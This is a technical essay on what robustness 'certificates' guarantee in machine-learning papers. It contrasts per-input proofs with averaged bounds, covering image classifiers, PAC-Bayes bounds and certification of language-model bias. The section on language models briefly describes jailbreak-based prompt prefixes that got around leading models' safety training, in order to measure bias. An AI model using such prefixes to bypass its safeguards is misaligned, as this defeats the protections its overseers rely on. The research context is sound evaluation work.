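Calibrating a separate threshold for each class would help, but it takes much more data. At r = 0.25, the formula gives a threshold that approves nothing if there are fewer than 62 calibration inputs, so ImageNet's 1,000 classes would need at least 62,000, each with a full certificate of 2,000 runs. With only 62 per class, the threshold would have to reject every uncertified calibration image. Developers also can't calibrate for unlabelled groups. For example, if photographs taken at night make up 5% of the inputs, the system could approve a flipped prediction on all of them and still meet the 5% limit.

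## How robustness papers move from one reading to the other

Most papers on certified robustness prove guarantees for individual inputs, then summarize the whole model with one number. Others start from a distribution and call a bound on an average a "certificate". The word "any" often hides the difference, since it refers to every prediction in "no attack can change any of these predictions" but to one randomly drawn example in "the model is right on any unseen example with probability 98%".

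### From certified inputs to a robust model

Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, use "certificate" in both senses within one abstract. They introduce it as a guarantee "for a given network and test input". A few lines later they report a network and a certificate that no attack that changes each MNIST pixel by at most 0.1 "can cause more than 35% test error". That second certificate covers 10,000 images at once. They obtain it in three steps:

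1. For each pair of classes, they compute a limit on how fast the gap between the two scores can change as the input moves. This is a Lipschitz constant for the ℓ∞ norm. It depends only on the network's weights, so one calculation serves every input.
2. For each test image, they multiply the limit by ε = 0.1. If the correct class leads every other class by more than that, no allowed perturbation can change the answer.
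3. They count the images that fail this check, about 3,500 of the 10,000.

The result is a proof of robustness at about 6,500 particular images. A strong gradient attack fooled the network on about 15% of the test images, so roughly 20% were neither proved robust nor fooled by the attack. The 35% upper limit on the network's error also depends on the proof method. When the researchers applied a different bound, by Eric Wong and Zico Kolter, to the same network, the limit was 99%.

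Raghunathan and colleagues state the exact scope of the 35% in their introduction: "no attack can misclassify more than 35% of the test examples". Treating that figure as a limit on the adversarial risk for new digits is fairly safe, because with 10,000 images the margin of error is only about one point if the images didn't influence the network's design. It is a bigger mistake to conclude that each digit has a 65% chance of being safe. An image either passes the check or fails it, and a reader can find out which by running the network once on that image and comparing the gap with the limit.

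Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, make three claims in their abstract, each about a different set of inputs:

| Wording in the abstract | Inputs | What they prove |
|---|---|---|
| "provably robust", "on the training data" | training examples | no allowed perturbation makes the network misclassify a training example that has a certificate |
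| "guaranteed to detect all adversarial examples" | new inputs | an input that passes the check isn't a perturbed version, within ε, of an input that the network got right |
| "provably has less than 5.8% test error" | MNIST test images | 94.18% of the images are correctly classified and certified at ε = 0.1 |

The claim about training data is conditional. Their first corollary covers only the examples that pass a test, and they add that the trained network is guaranteed to be robust "if we achieve low loss". Every training point passed in a toy problem with two-dimensional inputs. On real data, their method for training "provably robust" classifiers left 5.82% of test inputs without a certificate on MNIST, 21.90% on recordings of human activity, 34.53% on clothing images and 40.67% on house-number photos, each at the radius chosen for that dataset.

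The claim about detection describes the abstention rule from the section on live inputs. Wong and Kolter state in the body of the paper that the claim holds only if the attacker's budget is at most ε, and Cullen and colleagues object to relying on that condition. Even without an attack, the detector would flag the 402 MNIST test images that the network gets right without a certificate, and possibly some of the 180 that it gets wrong, for a total of between 4.0% and 5.8% of the test set. Wong and Kolter also point out that the network "could still be predicting the wrong class" at an input that passes.

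Wong and Kolter's 5.8% comes from counting the images that have no certificate, which are 582 of the 10,000. The exact figure is therefore 5.82%, so "less than 5.8%" is slightly too low. An attack succeeded on 411 images, so the true number of vulnerable or misclassified images is between 411 and 582. Applying the figure to future digits requires a statistical argument, but Wong and Kolter write that generalization guarantees are "not something we address in this paper".

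The short wording is convenient and understandable. An abstract has no room for 10,000 certificates, and researchers have summarized classifiers by test error for decades, knowing that it only estimates the error on new data. A single number also allows comparisons. Wong and Kolter could compare their 5.8% with the earlier 35% because both refer to the same images and radius. The problem is that "provably" applies to the count of certified images, but readers easily extend it to the estimate for new ones.

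### What "certifiably robust" means

Cohen and colleagues call a classifier certifiably robust if "for any input x, one can easily obtain a guarantee" that the prediction is constant within some set around x. This definition only requires that a proof be available, so the set can be arbitrarily small and the prediction can be wrong.

The classifier sign(x) meets the definition of certifiably robust at every input except 0, even when the class means are ±0.2 and its adversarial risk at ε = 0.5 is 62%. A classifier that always returns the same label also meets it, with an infinite radius at every input.

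Readers tend to take "certifiably robust" to mean proven robust. Brau and colleagues stress that certifiability and robustness are logically independent, and they warn that people use "robustness", "certification" and "verification" inconsistently. Their own definition requires a program that returns a nonzero radius for each input, but doesn't specify how large the radii must be.

Cohen and colleagues write in their abstract that smoothing turns a classifier that works well under Gaussian noise into one that is certifiably robust. The theorem holds for every base classifier, and good performance under noise is needed only to make the certificates useful. The phrase "any input" is slightly too strong for smoothing, since CERTIFY abstains on some inputs. Cohen and colleagues are more careful with the 49%, which they label approximate.

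This is the gap behind the remark by Mangal and colleagues that the global guarantee is "often left unspecified in the literature". They believe that researchers understand what it is, but say that a precise version was missing, which their theorem about attacked distributions supplies. They also list three things that people mean by a "certified defense":

- training a model to minimize its worst-case loss,
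- measuring the share of test inputs that the model gets right and a method certifies,
- checking each input during use and abstaining when the check fails.

Buyers of a system with a "certified defense" should ask whether the vendor computes certificates for the inputs the system receives, computed them only for test inputs, or only used certified training. A vendor that only used certified training may not have computed a certificate for any input.

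Even a paper about precise guarantees can easily drop a condition. Mangal and colleagues state in Theorem 5.4 that if the system answers at x, then x is not an adversarial example. They limit the attacker's budget in the surrounding text and the proof, but not in the theorem statement. Anyone who copies only the theorem will make a claim that is false for stronger attackers.

### When a certificate bounds an average

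Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, start from the distribution. Their "certificate of robustness" is an upper limit on the average loss when an attacker may shift the whole distribution. The attacker has one shared budget: the average squared distance that inputs move must be at most ρ. (Other costs are possible, but this is the one in their experiments.) The derivation has three steps:

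1. Charge the attacker γ for each unit of squared distance. For each example z₀, let φ(z₀) be the largest value of "loss minus charge" that the attacker can reach by moving z₀ anywhere.
2. For any attack, the average loss equals the average of "loss minus charge" plus the average charge. The first part is at most the average of φ, and the second is at most γρ.
3. The training examples are only a sample from D, so add an error term that covers the sampling.

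With high probability over the training data, this gives

worst average loss ≤ γρ + (average of φ over the training examples) + error term

An attacker with an average budget can cause many more errors than one with a limit on each input. For sign(x), the error is 6.7% if the attacker may move each input by at most 0.5. Any such attack has an average squared distance of at most 0.25, so it fits within a budget of ρ = 0.25. But an attacker with that budget can also leave most inputs alone and move those near the boundary farther than 0.5. The budget is enough to push every input within about 1.43 of 0 to the wrong side, which raises the error to 28.3%. The input 1.2 is one of those that flip, but its certificate of radius 1.2 still holds because the attacker moves it slightly farther than 1.2.

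A certificate in this sense therefore also limits adversarial risk, but the limit can be loose, and it doesn't protect any particular input. Wong and Kolter similarly wrote that it isn't clear how to translate these guarantees to ordinary norm-bounded attackers. The guarantees do limit the risk from those attackers, because every attack within the ball fits the shared budget.

Sinha and colleagues correctly describe the scope of their guarantee in the abstract as the "population loss". They acknowledge that the bounds may be too large for security-critical use, because the error term grows with the size of the model. They leave that term out of the plots that compare the certificate with performance on test data. The plotted curves stay above the measured losses, which is encouraging, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this without the error term.

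The inequality from Sinha and colleagues can also cover a single input. For one test example, it bounds the loss at every point within squared distance ρ of that example. Suppose the loss is cross-entropy on the predicted label, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives that label. If the bound is below ln 2, or about 0.69, the predicted class keeps more than half of the probability at all of those points, so the prediction can't change and the bound gives a per-input certificate. This requires computing φ exactly, which Sinha and colleagues can do efficiently only for smooth networks and a large enough γ.

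A "risk certificate" is the value of a PAC-Bayes bound on the ordinary error rate, with no attacker. *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks* (Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues, 2020) computes such certificates for networks that draw new random weights for each prediction. The bound's failure probability covers both the sampling of the training data and the random weight draws used to estimate the training error.

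They describe the result as a certificate that "guarantees the quality of predictions on unseen examples", which someone who works on adversarial robustness may read as a promise about each new prediction. But in the abstract they require the unseen data to come "from the same distribution as the training data", and they define risk as an expected loss. For sign(x), a risk certificate of 2.5% would be true, since its clean error is 2.3%, but a small shift could still flip the prediction at x = 0.3.

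The short form is natural in learning theory, where "unseen examples" always means fresh draws from the same distribution. It also highlights an advantage of the method, which can use all the data for training and still produce a guarantee. These certificates were much tighter than earlier ones, and on MNIST and CIFAR-10 they were small enough to be informative. This is partly because Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues choose the starting distribution P using one part of the data and compute the certificate on the rest, so the final distribution doesn't have to move far from P. *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (2025) still uses the term in its title.

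Sabanayagam and colleagues combine the two vocabularies in their "generalization certificates" for Bayesian linear regression. Some of their theorems bound the ordinary loss on new data and others bound the loss under attack, both for the usual Bayesian distribution over weights and for one fitted to attacked data. Readers have to check which loss each theorem covers, because the overview table lists Theorem 4.4 under the loss under attack and Theorem 4.5 under the ordinary loss, but the list of contributions reverses them.

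All of these certificates are averages over inputs and weights. They also assume that the labels come from a true linear rule plus Gaussian noise, which is a stronger assumption than independent draws from an unknown D. A per-input certificate needs neither assumption. Sabanayagam and colleagues state the assumption about labels at the start of the section with the theorems, but someone who knows only the term "generalization certificate" wouldn't expect it.

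### Certificates for language models

A language model accepts so many prompts that a guarantee about all of them is usually infeasible to prove, and often false. Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, put the number of possible prompts at about 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ for a typical length limit. They argue that some prompt will always produce a biased answer, so a certificate should bound how often this happens. Existing neural network verifiers also don't scale to these models and need access to the weights.

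Their method, LLMCert-B, works like this:

1. Fix a set of prompts that are identical except for the demographic group they mention.
2. Draw a random prefix and put it in front of every prompt in the set.
3. Send each prompt to the model separately.
4. Run a bias detector on the answers. The set passes if the detector finds no difference in treatment.
5. Repeat with new prefixes, count the passes and compute a Clopper–Pearson interval for the probability of passing.

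They use three distributions of prefixes. The first consists of random tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes). The second mixes known jailbreaks, which are texts that get a model to ignore its safety training. The third adds noise to the numbers that represent a jailbreak inside the model, so it requires an open model. They found that prefixes based on jailbreaks easily got around the safety training of leading models.

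Suppose 97 of 100 random prefixes pass. The 95% confidence interval for the pass rate is 91.5% to 99.4%. This interval is valid for prefixes drawn from the chosen distribution, but it doesn't limit an attacker who picks the prefix. If 3% of prefixes produce biased answers, an attacker who keeps drawing from the same distribution has an even chance of finding one within 23 attempts, and can then use it every time.

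CERTIFY bounds the vote share in randomized smoothing in the same way, but the Neyman–Pearson argument then turns that average into a guarantee for every point in a ball. LLMCert-B needs only the average because it makes no claim about prefixes outside the distribution.

In their abstract, Chaudhary and colleagues describe their certificate as a bound on the probability of unbiased responses "for any set of counterfactual prompts", where the sets are "sampled from a distribution". Here "any" means a random set. They later put this more clearly as "any random counterfactual prompt set in the distribution". Their formal definition is exact, and in it a certificate depends on the distribution, the detector and the model.

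The detector matters as much as the distribution. If 80% of the prompt sets get unbiased answers and the detector misses the bias in a quarter of the rest, 85% will pass. Collecting more samples would narrow the interval around 85% without revealing the error.

Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, certify against random changes to a prompt, such as typing errors or a different layout. They announce this restriction in the title. In the simplest version of their theory, each of the n numbers that make up an input changes independently by at most c. With probability at least 1 − φ, one output of the model then moves by less than

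C + cγ√(2n ln(2m/φ))

on all m inputs of a given finite list at once. C is a limit on the average shift that the changes cause, and γ is a Lipschitz constant. The m comes from a union bound over the list. They call this quantity a "robustness radius", but it measures how far the output moves, so a smaller value is better. For a certified radius, larger is better.

The formula is weak when γ refers to Euclidean distance. No allowed change is then longer than c√n, so the output can never move by more than cγ√n. With m = 200 and φ = 0.05, the formula's second term alone is more than four times that. The formula can help when γ refers to another distance, such as the ℓ1 norm. A second version, C + √(Vm/φ), needs only a limit V on the variance of the output's change. It seems more useful for language models, because some of their parts may have no Lipschitz constant.

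Zhou and colleagues distinguish certificates for single examples from certificates for a population, which many papers don't. They tested three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on nine classification tasks, including only tasks on which the models did well with clean prompts and lost more than 1% of their performance under perturbation. For each task they took 200 examples, applied 200 perturbations to each, and held out 15% of the data for the population certificates, which leaves 30 examples with 6,000 perturbed prompts. If all 6,000 prompts passed some test, the 95% lower bound for new examples would be only 90.5%, because prompts made from the same example aren't independent and the sample size is therefore 30. Treating the prompts as independent would give a bound of 99.95%.

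Other recent papers use "certify" differently. *COFT*, a 2026 method for reducing bias in step-by-step reasoning, certifies a set of candidate tokens at each step. The guarantee is marginal, like that of the proxy certificates in the previous section. It applies to each step separately, so a 1% risk per token puts no useful limit on the risk for a 100-token answer. In tests, the method also reduced standard measures of bias by 30% to 55%, but the guarantee doesn't cover that reduction. *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) certifies how a model with a narrow job, such as customer support, behaves outside its intended domain.

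The main meanings compare as follows:

| Source | What the certificate limits | Averaged over | Changes covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raghunathan and colleagues, one input | whether the image can be misclassified | nothing | every perturbation in the ball |
| Raghunathan and colleagues, the 35% | share of errors | 10,000 test images | every perturbation in the ball |
| Sinha and colleagues | loss | inputs from D | every shift within an average budget |
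| Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues | error rate | inputs from D and random weights | none |
| Sabanayagam and colleagues | regression loss | inputs from D and random weights | none, or every ℓ2 perturbation, depending on the theorem |
| Chaudhary and colleagues | how often answers pass a bias detector | random prefixes | prefixes from the stated distribution |
| Zhou and colleagues | how far an output moves | nothing, but it can fail for unlucky perturbations | random perturbations |

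### Separate evidence in aviation

Aviation regulators have a practical reason to keep these guarantees apart. In 2021 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published early guidance on machine learning in aircraft. In a passage quoted by Aviation Today (2021), the agency says the main challenge is guaranteeing that training on sampled data "can generalize with an adequate performance on unseen operational data", which is a question about a distribution.

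EASA's research project MLEAP treats robustness separately from data quality and generalization. The agency's *The research objectives and expected outcome* lists one task on whether the data sets are complete and representative, another on quantifying generalization guarantees, and a third on verifying the robustness and stability of the learning algorithm and the model. Slides from EASA's *MLEAP Project* (2023) mention empirical, statistical and formal methods for the third task.

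This division matches the two kinds of guarantee. The task on data sets addresses the assumption behind every generalization bound, that the sample comes from the distribution that matters. The third task also covers the learning algorithm, which makes sense because certified accuracy varied so much between networks that differed only in their random seed.

### Five questions for judging a claim

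These questions usually reveal what a robustness claim covers:

1. **Which inputs?** The claim may cover one input, a finite list, a random draw from a distribution or every possible input. Replace "any" with "every" and then with "a random", and check which version the authors prove.
2. **What is random?** It could be the noise, the test set, the training data, the weights or the model's answers. Each source needs its own failure probability, and it should be clear whether that probability covers one certificate or all of them.
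3. **Which perturbations?** Look for a norm and a radius. Check whether the limit applies to each input or to an average, and whether the guarantee covers the worst perturbation or a random one.
4. **Which label?** A certificate compares the prediction with the model's own prediction at the input. Certified accuracy uses the label of the clean input, and for language models the judge is often another program.
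5. **Which model?** The guarantee may hold for a smoothed classifier, for randomly drawn weights or for a system that abstains. It doesn't transfer to a retrained network, and usually not to the base classifier.

The three claims below come from the papers discussed above. Wong and Kolter's claim that a network "provably has less than 5.8% test error" under attack concerns a fixed list of images, and the proof involves no randomness apart from possible rounding errors. The statement about new digits does involve randomness and should come separately:

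For 94.18% of the MNIST test images, this network's classification is correct and certified to stay correct under any change of at most 0.1 per pixel. If the 10,000 images are independent draws that didn't influence the network's design, then with 95% confidence, at most about 6.2% of new digits from the same source are misclassified or uncertified.

For the "risk certificate" of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, the answer to the third question is that the claim covers no perturbations, and the answer to the fifth is a network with random weights:

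With probability at least 1 − β over the training data and the simulation, a network whose weights are drawn from the learned distribution mislabels at most a fraction r of new, unaltered examples from the training distribution.

The claim of Chaudhary and colleagues needs a prompt set, a prefix distribution and a detector. With the invented count of 97 passes out of 100, it becomes:

> For this model and these prompts, a prefix drawn at random from this distribution has a probability between 91.5% and 99.4% of leading to answers that pass this bias detector. Intervals computed this way contain the true probability at least 95% of the time.
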